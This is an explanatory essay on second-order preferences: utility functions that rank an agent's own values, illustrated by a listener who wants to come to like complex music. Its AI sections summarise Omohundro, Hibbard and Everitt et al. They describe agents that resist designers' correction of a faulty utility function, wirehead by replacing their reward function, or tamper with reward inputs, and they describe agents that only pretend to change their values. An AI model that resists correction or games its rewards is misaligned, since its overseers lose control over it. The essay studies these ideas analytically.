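# Values about one's own values: utility functions that take utility functions as inputs

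## What it means to have values about one's own values

Some agents care which values they hold as well as what happens in the world. A person who likes simple music, for example, may want to come to like complex music. Choosing a different record this evening won't give them that taste. Philosophers call this kind of wish a second-order preference (or meta-preference), meaning a preference about which first-order preferences to have. First-order preferences are the ordinary kind, such as preferring a song to a string quartet. Since the early 1970s, philosophers and economists have tried to fit second-order preferences into the theory of rational choice. This is awkward because the theory normally starts from an agent's values and works out what the agent should do, but here the agent wants to change some of those values.

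### What an ordinary utility function leaves out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent prefers X to Y. If the agent can rank any two outcomes, and ranks A above C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C, then a utility function can usually represent its preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes it prefers.

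Suppose two listeners both assign a utility of 6 to an evening of simple music and 2 to an evening of complex music. The first is content with this. The second finds it a bit embarrassing and would love to be the sort of person who gets lost in a late Beethoven quartet. If offered tickets for one night that wouldn't affect their tastes, both would choose simple music. The same utility function over evenings describes both listeners, so it doesn't capture the second listener's wish, which is about the utilities themselves. Raising the second listener's utility for complex music from 2 to 7 wouldn't capture the wish either, because a 7 describes someone who already likes complex music.

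Uncertainty doesn't change this. The orthodox way of dealing with it is expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. The philosopher Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, writes the value of an act a as

V(a) = the sum, over all states of the world w, of P(w, supposing a) × U(a & w)

where P is the agent's degree of belief and U its utility function. Suppose one concert hall is three times as likely to put on simple music as complex music, and at another hall the odds are even. The first hall is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 to either listener and the second is worth 4, so the theory requires both of them to go to the first. The listener with the wish and the listener without it still come out the same.

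Pettigrew compares utilities to temperatures, which can be stated equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we double every utility and add 1, the listeners' 6 and 2 become 13 and 5, which represent the same preferences just as well. The original numbers therefore don't show that the listeners like simple music three times as much as complex music. Changing the scale does preserve which outcome ranks higher and which of two differences in utility is larger.

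An obvious repair would be to give a higher number to worlds in which a certain listener loves Beethoven. Pettigrew's set-up permits this, because it assigns a utility to an act together with a state of the world, all things considered, and a description of the world can include the listener's tastes. But the result is a different kind of function, because it has values among its inputs. If those values are the agent's own, the function has itself (or something very close to itself) among its inputs.

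### Value states, and whether they really change

A value state, which some papers call a "type", is the set of values an agent holds at a given time, treated as something the agent can choose or rank. Each value state has a first-order utility, which measures how good outcomes in the world are according to those values, leaving aside which values anybody holds. The two listeners have the same first-order utility but differ in what they think of having it.

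A person's preferences can change without a change in value state. Someone who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may well stop preferring fluoride toothpaste, though she wants good teeth as much as ever. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that a great deal of apparent preference change is like this. They explained addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising as stable preferences responding to new prices, incomes and information. If they are right about music too, the listener has always wanted rich musical experience and only lacks the training to get it from a quartet. The listener's utility function would then stay the same throughout, and taking lessons would not be puzzling.

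The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the opposite view. It lists the refinement of taste among the things that are hard to understand without real preference change, and it expresses doubt that changes of belief can account for every case. Real preference change also seems the more natural explanation when a listener who knows what complex music is like, and doesn't care for it, comes to like it. Still, the Stigler and Becker reading is always available for a real person, so what follows assumes that the person who comes to like complex music has changed what they value, not discovered something new about what they valued before.

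### Wanting new values as a means

People want new tastes for different reasons. One listener wants to like complex music in order to have the company of new colleagues, who spend their evenings at chamber concerts. Another wants to like it only because they think it better to be someone who loves that music. Philosophers call the first preference extrinsic, since it derives from other preferences by way of beliefs, and the second intrinsic. A rough test is to offer both listeners the company without the taste. The first should no longer want the taste, while the second still will.

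Elijah Millgram, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, gives an example of wanting a preference purely as a means. A car salesman makes himself prefer the useless accessories that his brand sells, because a salesman who likes them sells more. After he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all of those accessories. He remembers how he acquired the preference and declines to act on it. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine preference, since it lacked the links to other reasons that a genuine one has. If that holds in general, it would be hard to acquire values by deciding to. But Millgram leaves room for a preference that develops those links along the way. A taste for music that grows over years of listening seems a good candidate, because the listener can eventually say what there is to like in the music.

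A person can want new values as a means to something else or for their own sake, and only the second wish requires a utility function that takes values as inputs. An ordinary utility function over outcomes, combined with beliefs about what the new values would bring, is enough to produce the first. For example, someone might want to acquire a taste because it would bring them their colleagues' company, which is an outcome like any other.

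### Where the idea comes from

Harry Frankfurt gave the idea its modern form in 1971, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", where he argued that persons differ from other creatures because they can want to want things. In his terms, as set out in Pomona College lecture notes on the paper, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is narrower. It is a desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that moves one to act. Frankfurt needs this notion because of cases like the doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. An unwilling addict, by contrast, has the craving and wants it not to move him. On Frankfurt's view the addict's will is not free, because it is not the will he wants to have. Frankfurt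 calls creatures with no second-order volitions wantons. A wanton can be clever about getting what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

A listener could be like the doctor, curious for an evening about what the quartet lovers hear. The more interesting case is a listener who has something closer to a volition and wants the new taste to determine what they listen to from then on.

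Frankfurt wrote about desires, which one can have one at a time. Decision theory needs comparisons, and Richard Jeffrey supplied them in "Preference among Preferences", which The Journal of Philosophy (1974) printed in a double issue on preference and probability. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes the device. Jeffrey treats preference as a connective that joins two sentences and makes a new sentence. Write "S pref C" for "the listener prefers that simple music plays rather than complex music". That is itself a sentence, so it can go on either side of the connective, and one can write

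(C pref S) pref (S pref C)

for a listener who would prefer to have the opposite preference. Both "S pref C" and the longer formula can be true of one person without contradiction, since one compares kinds of music and the other compares ways of being disposed towards them. Nothing stops anyone from nesting the formula again, and the Pomona College notes duly ask why one should stop at the second order. The trick does depend on what preferences are about. Most philosophers take their objects to be propositions, and a preference makes a perfectly good proposition. Economists more often think of bundles of goods, and a bundle of goods has no slot in it for a preference.

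In 1974, the economist Amartya Sen ranked whole preference orderings in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*. He used the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Sen suggested that a person can have one ordering of the outcomes and also a moral ranking of possible orderings, which places an ordering that leads to cooperation above the selfish one. Because each item in Sen's ranking is a complete set of preferences, it is the closest precursor to a ranking of value states.

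Among other things, Jeffrey wanted to describe *akrasia*, or acting against one's better judgement. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), which adapts a standard theory of belief revision to preferences, accordingly treats his cases, Frankfurt's volitions and Sen's moral commitments as conflicts between two preferences, one of which seems to have priority. Whether the second-order preference deserves that priority is disputed.

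The term has other uses, which can mislead. In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, the economist Jun Hyun Ji (2025) starts from examples such as someone who wishes they enjoyed coffee more than alcohol, but takes "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it. Ji illustrates the difference with a woman called Amy who finds the dishes undone. She may mind that they are undone, that her husband deliberately chose not to do them, or that he dislikes doing them even when he does them willingly. Only the complaint about his choice concerns a preference in Ji's sense. The listener's wish is more like the complaint about what he dislikes, because a person can dutifully put on quartets and sit through them without liking them. Ji's basic model also assumes an agent that cares only about the act of choosing and not about its outcomes,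 though a later version includes outcomes.

*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of people's preferences from their response times, uses "second-order preference" in another sense, to mean a comparison of how strong two preferences are. For example, someone may prefer tea to coffee more strongly than they prefer apples to pears, without having any view about which preferences to have.

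### The music example

The listener could have either of two value states, s or c. In s the listener likes simple music, and in c the listener likes complex music. The listener could also lead a life full of simple music or a life full of complex music, and each value state assigns a first-order utility to each life.

| | Simple-music life | Complex-music life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by s | 6 | 2 |
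| Judged by c | 1 | 9 |

The listener is now in s and can move to c. After a change, the listener lives as the new values prefer, so this listener has something like a volition, unlike the curious doctor. Staying in s therefore means living the simple-music life, and moving to c means living the complex-music life. I assume for now that the numbers in the two rows share one scale, which is a substantive assumption because utility functions can be rescaled so freely.

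According to s, staying is worth 6 and moving is worth 2, so moving loses 4. According to c, staying is worth 1 and moving is worth 9, so moving gains 8. The two functions rank the options in opposite order, even if they turn out not to share a common scale, because each ranking compares only values from the same function.

Real choices can look much like this. Pettigrew describes Aneri, who is choosing between work as a conservation officer and training for the police. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, and with her current values the conservation job would suit her and police work would frustrate her. But people's values tend to shift to fit their jobs. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her today. She can expect to approve of either choice afterwards,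 as can the listener.

Pettigrew's Cheragh wants to write a novel, but knows that writing it will raise her literary standards above what the novel can meet. If she writes it, she will wish she hadn't, and if she doesn't, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. So we can't settle such cases in general by asking which choice the agent will later be glad of, because Aneri would be glad of either choice and Cheragh would be glad of neither.

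Pettigrew lists several standards by which a choice like the move from s to c might be rational: the values the agent has when deciding, the values it will have when the effects arrive, the values it holds for longest, or some weighted mixture of them all. The first already raises a problem in the listener's case. Measured by the first-order utility function of s, the move lowers utility by 4, yet the listener likes simple music and wants to move. Either the new taste would bring some gain in the world that the table leaves out, or the listener cares about the taste itself.

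## Would an agent that cares only about the world change its values?

Suppose the listener cares only about how their life goes, not about which tastes they have. If they would still choose to move from s to c, their ordinary preferences would explain the move, and we would not need to give them values about values.

We can find out with the current-values test, which evaluates a change of values using the utility function the agent has before the change. For the listener this is the function of s, under which moving lowers utility by 4. The test does not count the 9 that the listener would give the complex-music life after moving, because that rating comes from a function they don't have yet.

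### The argument for keeping one's goals

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will try to protect its utility function from change. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) give a short version of the argument in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. A machine that wants only to make paperclips might consider wanting thumbtacks instead. Since it hasn't switched yet, it would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and would almost certainly keep the old one.

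The paperclips are the machine's final goal, and anything it wants as a means to them is an instrumental goal. Keeping the final goal intact is one such instrumental goal, and it is useful for nearly any final goal the machine could have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists it among the proposed "convergent" goals, alongside others such as resources and information.

The argument fits in one line. Let O(u) be the outcome that results when the agent acts on the utility function u. Then

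u_s(O(u_s)) ≥ u_s(O(u_c))

because an agent acting on u_s picks the best available outcome according to u_s, and O(u_c) is only one of the outcomes it could have picked. For the listener, this is just the statement that 6 is at least 2.

The inequality rests on two assumptions: that an agent's values affect the world only through what the agent does, and that the agent is good at doing what its values recommend. If both hold, the listener could keep their own tastes, behave as if they had the tastes of c, and achieve anything they could have achieved by actually having them. Most exceptions to Omohundro's argument come from cases where one of these assumptions fails.

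### Schmidhuber's rule and Hibbard's proposition

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives an early formal version of the current-values test. A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than carrying on as it is. Carrying on includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a rewrite that passes is also better than waiting for another one. The utility function is part of the code, so the machine can rewrite it too if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. If the listener were a Gödel machine, they could not change their utility function, because they would first have to prove that 2 is greater than 6.

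Schmidhuber also describes a looser rule, under which the machine may make any rewrite it can prove is no worse. This would allow harmless changes, such as doubling all the listener's utilities and adding 1. Under either rule the machine has to pass up some good rewrites, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. The Gödel machine keeps its values because Schmidhuber gave it a rule that requires this, so it isn't evidence that agents in general keep theirs.

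Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tried to derive the same behaviour from the way an agent plans. In his model, a policy is a rule that takes the history so far and returns two things: the agent's next action and the policy the agent will use after that. An agent can therefore change itself by picking a new policy. The value of a policy π after a history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha′)

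where a′ and π′ are the action and the next policy that π picks, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. The value of what follows an action is an average over the observations the agent might receive. At every step, Hibbard's agent picks the pair of action and policy with the highest value, and his proposition is that it will always pick its own present policy again.

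The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, that policy would have to do better after at least one possible observation. It would then pick a better pair of action and policy than Hibbard's agent would in the same position. But Hibbard's agent picks the best pair by definition, so this is impossible.

The same u appears at every step of the formula, however the agent modifies itself, so the agent already applies the current-values test. Hibbard also assumes that γ is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The last assumption matters a lot because it keeps the agent as it is when changing and not changing come out equal.

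### Three ways to judge the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) removed the tie-breaking rule and also examined agents that don't apply the current-values test. At each step, their agent takes an action and receives a percept, which is whatever the environment sends back. A utility function gives the history so far a number between 0 and 1, and the agent wants a high total, with later steps discounted by γ as in Hibbard's model.

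To allow for changes of value, Everitt and colleagues give each action two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a choice of the utility function for the next step. The agent can choose any utility function in a given set at any time. A real agent would have much less freedom, but this assumption makes the result stronger, because an agent that declines to change its values when it can do so at will should also decline when it has few opportunities. They also model an agent that rewrites its policy directly.

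The utility functions take only world actions and percepts as inputs, not the record of which utility functions the agent has held. Everitt and colleagues call this modification independence, and it is a precise way of saying that the agent cares only about the world.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It receives rewards for legal moves and for winning, and its utility at each step is the latest reward. The designer hopes it will look for good chess moves, but a bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it will do so depends on how it computes the value of its options.

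A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its value at time t is

expected sum over k of γ^(k−t) × u_(k+1)(history up to k)

where k runs over the present and future steps. A realistic agent judges all of them by the function it has now:

expected sum over k of γ^(k−t) × u_t(history up to k)

It also predicts that after its values change, it will act on the new ones. An ignorant agent uses the second formula, but it predicts the future as though its present policy would keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself.

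The music example separates the three agents, if we treat the rest of the listener's life as a single step.

| Listener's way of judging | Staying in s | Moving to c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 9 | Moves |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 2 | Stays |

The hedonistic listener compares a 6 from one utility function with a 9 from another, so their verdict assumes that the two functions share a scale. The ignorant listener expects to go on playing simple music after the move, and so expects to lose nothing. If they move, they will end up with a life that scores 2 by their old values. The realistic listener foresees this and needs only the numbers that s assigns.

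Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a function that returns 1 in every situation is always an optimal policy. It gives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + ..., or 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest total possible. With γ at 0.9, for instance, this is 10. So the hedonistic chess player types the command and has no further reason to play well. (Values that an agent picks because they are easy to satisfy are a problem of their own.)

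According to the theorem for ignorant agents, an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that lead to the same actions in the world and differ only in one self-modification. Such an agent has no reason either to change its values or to keep them, so it could adopt terrible ones by accident.

The theorem about realistic agents supports Omohundro. Suppose the agent starts with a policy that is optimal by the realistic formula. Then at every later step, whatever percepts it has received, its action is worth exactly as much by its original utility function as the action its original policy would have taken. The proof works forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act worse, by the original function, after some percept. The model gives every percept some chance of occurring, so adopting this policy would lower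 the expected total utility. An optimal agent won't adopt it, because keeping the original policy would avoid the loss.

This allows changes that make no difference by the original values, such as new code that runs faster and behaves the same way. But it applies to every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents.

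Everitt and colleagues call part of their result nearly tautological, because the realistic formula scores the agent by the same standard they use to measure its performance. The three theorems add to Omohundro's argument by stating what it requires. High intelligence isn't enough to make an agent keep its goals. The agent also has to foresee what a change of values will make it do and judge the result by its current values.

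The result also means that a designer doesn't need to give the agent a dislike of changing itself. Such a dislike might not work well anyway. In a talk that Self-Aware Systems published as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro imagined a system that feels a kind of nausea at the thought of altering its source code. He suggested that the system would treat the nausea as another problem to solve. It might build other agents to run the altered computations for it. A realistic agent has no motive to look for such loopholes, at least when a change would make it worse at getting what it already wants.

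### What the theorems leave out

The realistic chess player won't replace its utility function, because it foresees that its later self would then win fewer games. However, it might tamper with the chess program so that the program gives rewards for lost games. Its utility function would stay the same, but the inputs would be false. Everitt and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rule this out.

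Hibbard discusses a version of this problem from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations. Ring and Orseau argued that a reward-seeking agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists, because the box guarantees the maximum reward of 1 at each step and acting without it earns less on average. Hibbard proposes having the agent compute utility from its model of the environment, not directly from its observations. Such an agent wants its model to be accurate, and the box would make it less accurate. He shows this for two simple examples and doesn't claim a general proof.

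The listener might face a similar choice if there were headphones that turned any piece of music into a simple tune. Someone who values hearing simple music could wear them to a quartet concert and be perfectly happy, but someone who values simple music actually being played would gain nothing from them. Putting on the headphones changes neither person's values, so the current-values test for a change of values doesn't apply.

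The theorems also assume that the agent knows which of its actions will change it, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. People often don't know this about their own actions. The listener may take a few lessons out of politeness and find a year later that folk songs bore them. The theorems also don't cover changes that someone else makes to the agent.

The original utility function may also be a bad one, in which case an agent can pass the current-values test every time and still have values that nobody, on reflection, would have wanted it to keep. If the designers made a mistake in writing the function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. Everitt and colleagues add that if the designers meant the agent's utility function to change as it learned more about what to value, a realistic agent would want to turn itself into one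 that no longer learns.

### Whether dropping a goal has to be a mistake

So far, the agent has used its present utility function to rank whole futures, including the parts after its values change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether instrumental rationality alone requires this. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that dropping the goal is an error of instrumental rationality. Once the agent drops the goal, it no longer has it, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has.

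In a discussion of the paper on the internet forum LessWrong, a commenter and a co-author argued about a woman called Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she drops the goal. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She isn't failing at her goal on Tuesday, because she no longer has it, and on Monday she had no cake to refuse. So when did she go wrong?

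One critic answered that the mistake occurs when the agent decides. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue, but her choice will prevent it. That looks like an ordinary failure to take the means to one's end.

The critic is right about any agent whose utility function ranks whole futures. The listener's present function assigns a 6 to a life full of simple music, and it still applies to the later years even though the listener will have a different function by then. But Southan, Ward and Semler have a point about agents in general. An agent might have a goal merely in the sense that it pursues the goal for as long as it has it, and taking suitable means to the goal doesn't require such an agent to protect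 it. The current-values test therefore requires an agent that not only takes the means to its ends but also cares now about what happens later, including after its values have changed.

We have some reason to expect an agent to keep its desires, even if we assume little about what it wants. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires, and finds that instrumental rationality biases them towards choices that preserve those desires. Other considerations can, and sometimes should, outweigh this bias.

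### Changing because others are watching

Miller and colleagues report that Omohundro allowed for exceptions, naming three situations in which an agent would want to modify its utility function. In one, the agent prefers its function to have a particular form, which is already a value about values. In another, the function takes up a lot of storage. For example, suppose a machine wants one thing if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it has proved the conjecture, it can delete half of its utility function to save memory without changing its behaviour. In the third, which Miller and colleagues develop, others may treat the agent better if it has different values.

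They give three conditions that probably account for most such changes. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes, it cares how other agents will interact with it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. The first condition is the current-values test, and the other two explain how a change could pass it. An agent far more powerful than everyone around it wouldn't care much how others treated it, so it would have no reason of this sort to change.

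This is consistent with the theorems, because their assumptions rule out the situation. Hibbard assumes that the environment can't read the agent's program, and Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's percepts don't depend on its self-modifications. When people can see what an agent values and react to it, its values affect the world directly as well as through its actions.

Promises are the simplest case. A machine wants Alice to play Nice and offers her a reward for it. Suppose that her playing Nice raises the machine's utility by 10 and that giving her the reward lowers its utility by 3. Once Alice has played Nice, the machine gains nothing by giving her the reward, so it won't. Alice can work this out in advance, so she plays Mean and the machine gets 0. If the machine visibly gives itself a strong aversion to breaking promises, Alice will trust it and play Nice. It then gives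 her the reward and ends up with 10 − 3 = 7 by its old utility function. The same reasoning applies to threats that an agent wouldn't otherwise want to carry out.

Reputation can sometimes serve the same purpose if the parties expect to meet again. But Miller and colleagues point out that reputation is worth less to an agent that can rewrite its values. Such an agent could break a promise and then regain trust by publicly changing its values, and other agents know this.

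Bargaining gives an agent similar reasons to change its values, though the change can backfire. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, an agent that would find anything less than $80 unbearable will probably get $80. If both agents have made themselves like this, they both get nothing. An agent might also try to deter blackmailers by coming to hate giving in to them. But then it needs to tell a blackmailer from a barista who won't hand over a coffee until someone pays, and Miller and colleagues doubt that this distinction is easy to write down.

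Even becoming honest can leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An agent that can't lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is, and will lose nothing. But if it stays silent, the attackers will infer that the castle is weak and destroy it. If everyone knows that the agent can lie, the attackers learn nothing from its announcements and settle for raiding the fields. If the agent loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, it loses 5 on average if it can't lie and 2 if it can.

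In all these cases, the agent benefits from what others believe about its values. Judged by its old values, it would therefore do even better if it only pretended to change. Others will suspect this and look for evidence that is hard to fake. They may also worry that the agent has hidden a mechanism to restore its old values later. These suspicions make a real change less useful, because it earns less trust. They also explain why an agent might have to really change its values, if nothing less would convince others.

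### When each change passes and the result is still bad

Miller and colleagues describe a case where an agent passes the current-values test twice and ends up with a disaster. A machine that wants only paperclips and a machine that wants only thumbtacks form an alliance. So that they can trust each other, both change their utility functions to give half weight to each product. If each machine alone would make 40 of its favourite item, and together they will make 50 of each, the alliance is an improvement from 40 to 50 by the paperclip machine's original values.

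Then a third machine turns up unexpectedly. It loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless the other two adopt its values. Fighting would leave them with 30 of each item, while agreeing would lead to 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The half-and-half function assigns 30 to fighting and 100 to agreeing, so they agree, and the machine that started out wanting only paperclips now wants there to be none.

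A realistic agent of the kind Everitt and colleagues describe would have considered this second change before making the first, if it had foreseen it. But it couldn't foresee the third machine. Miller and colleagues suggest that when the paperclip machine first changed, it should have protected itself by adding another term that made it strongly averse to any later change that was worse by its original values. The drawback is that allies will trust the new values less if the old values can still undo them.

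Competition could have a similar effect more gradually. If many evenly matched agents are struggling to survive, one that cares slightly more about treating its allies well may attract better allies. The others then have to make the same change or die out, and the process can continue until the agents have given up nearly everything they originally wanted. Each step can pass the current-values test, because an agent that doesn't survive won't make any paperclips. Miller and colleagues note that the agents might avoid this by agreeing to limit the changes, as long as they could detect cheating. This is game theory about imaginary machines, so it shows that such changes can be rational but is little evidence of how common they would be.

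### Changing in order to try harder

An agent that isn't very good at acting on its values can also gain from new ones, even when nobody is watching. Someone may want to become a diplomat but find papers on foreign policy dull. An ideal agent would read them anyway for the sake of the career, but real people tend to put off boring things. A child who loves reading will probably read more than one who gets five dollars a book. So the aspiring diplomat might do well to develop an interest in foreign policy for its own sake, turning a means into an end in order to serve their original ambition.

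This carries some risk, because if they later give up on diplomacy, the interest may remain and compete for time with whatever they want by then. The agents in the theorems could never gain in this way, because they always do whatever scores highest and have no trouble motivating themselves.

### What the side benefit has to be worth

Let B be the value, on the scale of s, of whatever else the new taste would bring the listener. Moving to c is worth 2 + B and staying is worth 6, so the listener should move only if B is greater than 4. Suppose the taste would bring the company of the colleagues who go to chamber concerts. If that company is worth 5, moving is worth 7 and the listener should move. If it is worth 3, moving is worth 5 and they should stay. If it is worth 5 but the colleagues might not warm to the listener, moving is worth 2 + 5p, where p is the chance that they will, so the listener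 should move only if p is above 0.8.

However, B should include only what the listener can't get without the taste. If the colleagues would welcome anyone who comes along on Fridays, the listener could go to their concerts and play simple music for the rest of the week. If this lowers the value they get from music from 6 to 5, adding the company brings the total to 10, which is better than either staying as they are or changing their taste. Changing their taste is useful only if the colleagues can tell who is pretending, or if the listener would otherwise get bored and stop going after a month.

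B does not include the pleasure that the listener would later take in quartets, because s assigns value to simple music in particular. Under s, enjoying a quartet does not make up for the songs that the listener will no longer play. That pleasure would belong in B on Stigler and Becker's reading of the case.

The listener who wants the taste only for its own sake gets no side benefit, so B is 0. If they understand the test and still want to move, they must value having the taste itself at more than 4.

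## How to write a utility function that includes the agent's own values

A listener may want, for its own sake, to have a taste for complex music. The first-order utility function of s can't represent that wish. There are several ways to extend the function so that it can, and they sometimes give different answers about whether the listener should change.

### Ranking values and outcomes together

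The most flexible way is to rank combinations of values and outcomes. One such combination is (c, complex), which means having the tastes of c and living the complex-music life. Pivato (2024), in *Universal recursive preference structures*, starts from a set of outcomes and a set of "types", his word for value states, and gives each type its own ranking of all the pairs. Where numbers can represent these rankings, he writes them as

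v(t; t′, x)

where t is the value state the agent has when ranking, t′ is the value state in the pair, and x is the outcome. So v(s; c, complex) measures how good the listener, who is now in s, thinks it would be to have the tastes of c and a life full of quartets.

With two value states and two lives, the function consists of eight numbers. Here is one way to fill them in.

| Pair | Ranking of s | Ranking of c |
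|---|---|---|
| (s, simple) | 6 | 3 |
| (s, complex) | 2 | 2 |
| (c, simple) | 1 | 1 |
| (c, complex) | 7 | 9 |

The 6 and 2 at the top of the s column and the 1 and 9 at the bottom of the c column are the old first-order utilities. The other four numbers are new. This listener wants to change, because they put (c, complex) at 7 and their present situation at 6. But they give only 1 to (c, simple), the life of someone who loves quartets and never gets to hear one.

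Only comparisons within a column matter. We could multiply the c column by a hundred without affecting anything, so this approach doesn't require the two value states to share a scale. Pivato doesn't even require numbers. His rankings may leave some pairs unranked, which suits a listener who can't say whether it is better to be content with folk songs or devoted to Beethoven. Numbers can't express this, because two numbers are always equal or one is larger.

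An agent with a ranking like this might want to find a pair it would be happy to stay with. Pivato calls a pair recursively optimal if no other pair ranks higher according to its own value state. In the table, (s, simple) fails because (c, complex) ranks higher in s, while (c, complex) passes. If the listener in s lost interest in the new taste and their 7 for (c, complex) dropped to 2, (s, simple) would be recursively optimal too. The listener would then prefer whichever of the two pairs they were already in. Pivato points out that this can happen, so recursive optimality doesn't always determine what to choose.

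Ranking pairs also handles wishes about wishes. Pettigrew imagines wanting to be someone who values Handel above *The X Factor*, while hating himself for the snobbery of wanting this and wishing he were at peace with his low-brow tastes. He describes the last wish as a third-order utility, and thinks anything higher is a little far-fetched. There is no need to count levels in Pivato's framework, because a value state includes a ranking of value states. A listener who is content with simple music and one who is embarrassed by it are therefore in different value states, even though both assign 6 and 2 to the two lives. The embarrassed listener may rank being the content one above being themselves, which is the third-order wish. With two lives to choose from, splitting s into these two value states adds two rows and one column to the table.

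The main drawback is the size of the table. Ten value states and ten lives require 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 numbers. Pivato gives a more compact rule, in which each value state has an ideal pair of value state and life, and other pairs rank higher the closer they are to it. Suppose we measure both tastes and music from 0 (simplest) to 10 (most complex), and a listener with taste t would ideally have taste 4 + t/2 and music of the same complexity. Someone at 0 would like to be at 4. If they got there, they would like to be at 6, then at 7, and so on towards 8, where the ideal taste is the one they already have. A taste of 8 with music of complexity 8 is therefore recursively optimal.

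A rule based on distance suits people who want to adjust their values without replacing them. Pettigrew's Giang values seriousness in everything and can't see the point of frivolity, but he would like to be a bit more like his friend Gail, who values both. He doesn't want to stop preferring seriousness, so his ideal is a value state close to his own, which is easy to express with this rule.

Pairs are the right thing to rank when the worth of a life depends on whether the person living it has the tastes for it. (Whether a set of value states can be rich enough to contain every possible ranking of this kind is a mathematical question of its own.)

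### Adding a bonus for certain values

Many wishes are simpler than this. Perhaps the listener likes simple music exactly as much as before and also thinks it would be a fine thing to have the tastes of c. We can then keep the first-order utility and add a bonus b for the value state:

V(t′, x) = u_s(x) + b(t′)

If the bonus for s is 0, staying is worth 6 and moving is worth 2 + b(c), so moving is better if the bonus for c is more than 4. A bonus of 5 makes moving worth 7. Only the difference between the bonuses matters, so bonuses of 20 for s and 25 for c would lead to the same choice as bonuses of 0 and 5.

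The bonus is measured on the scale of s. If we double all the listener's first-order utilities, the threshold rises from 4 to 8 and the bonus must double too. The bonus doesn't depend on the scale of c or on the 9 that someone in c would give the complex-music life.

The bonus is measured on the listener's present scale, so we can add it to ordinary benefits. Suppose the new taste would also bring the company of colleagues, which the listener values at 3. Neither that company nor a bonus of 2 would be enough by itself to justify moving, but with both, moving is worth 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, so the listener should move.

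The bonus also fits into expected utility. Lessons might not work, in which case the listener would stay in s and go on with the simple-music life. If the lessons cost k in utility and work with probability p, they are worth taking when

p × (2 + b) + (1 − p) × 6 − k > 6

which simplifies to p × (b − 4) > k. With a bonus of 5 and an even chance of success, the listener should accept a cost of up to 0.5. That isn't much, although this listener really does want the taste.

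Whether to add a bonus depends on what the first-order utility already counts. Pettigrew once told his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother asked why he would want to do that, since he would end up eating broccoli and he hated it. The joke works because he presumably cares about the pleasure of eating, which broccoli would give him if he came to like it. If the listener likewise cares about enjoying music, then the first-order utility should count enjoyment as the outcome, and giving the complex-music life a 2 was a mistake. Correcting the 2 and also adding a bonus for the pleasure would count the pleasure twice.

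The additive form has a stranger consequence. With a bonus of 5, the four pairs come out like this:

| Pair | First-order utility | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (s, simple) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (s, complex) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (c, simple) | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| (c, complex) | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The best pair is now (c, simple). According to this function, the listener would most like to develop a love of quartets and then never listen to any. Normally that isn't an option, because after the change the listener lives according to their new tastes. But if they could acquire the taste and also move to an island with nothing but folk songs, they would do both.

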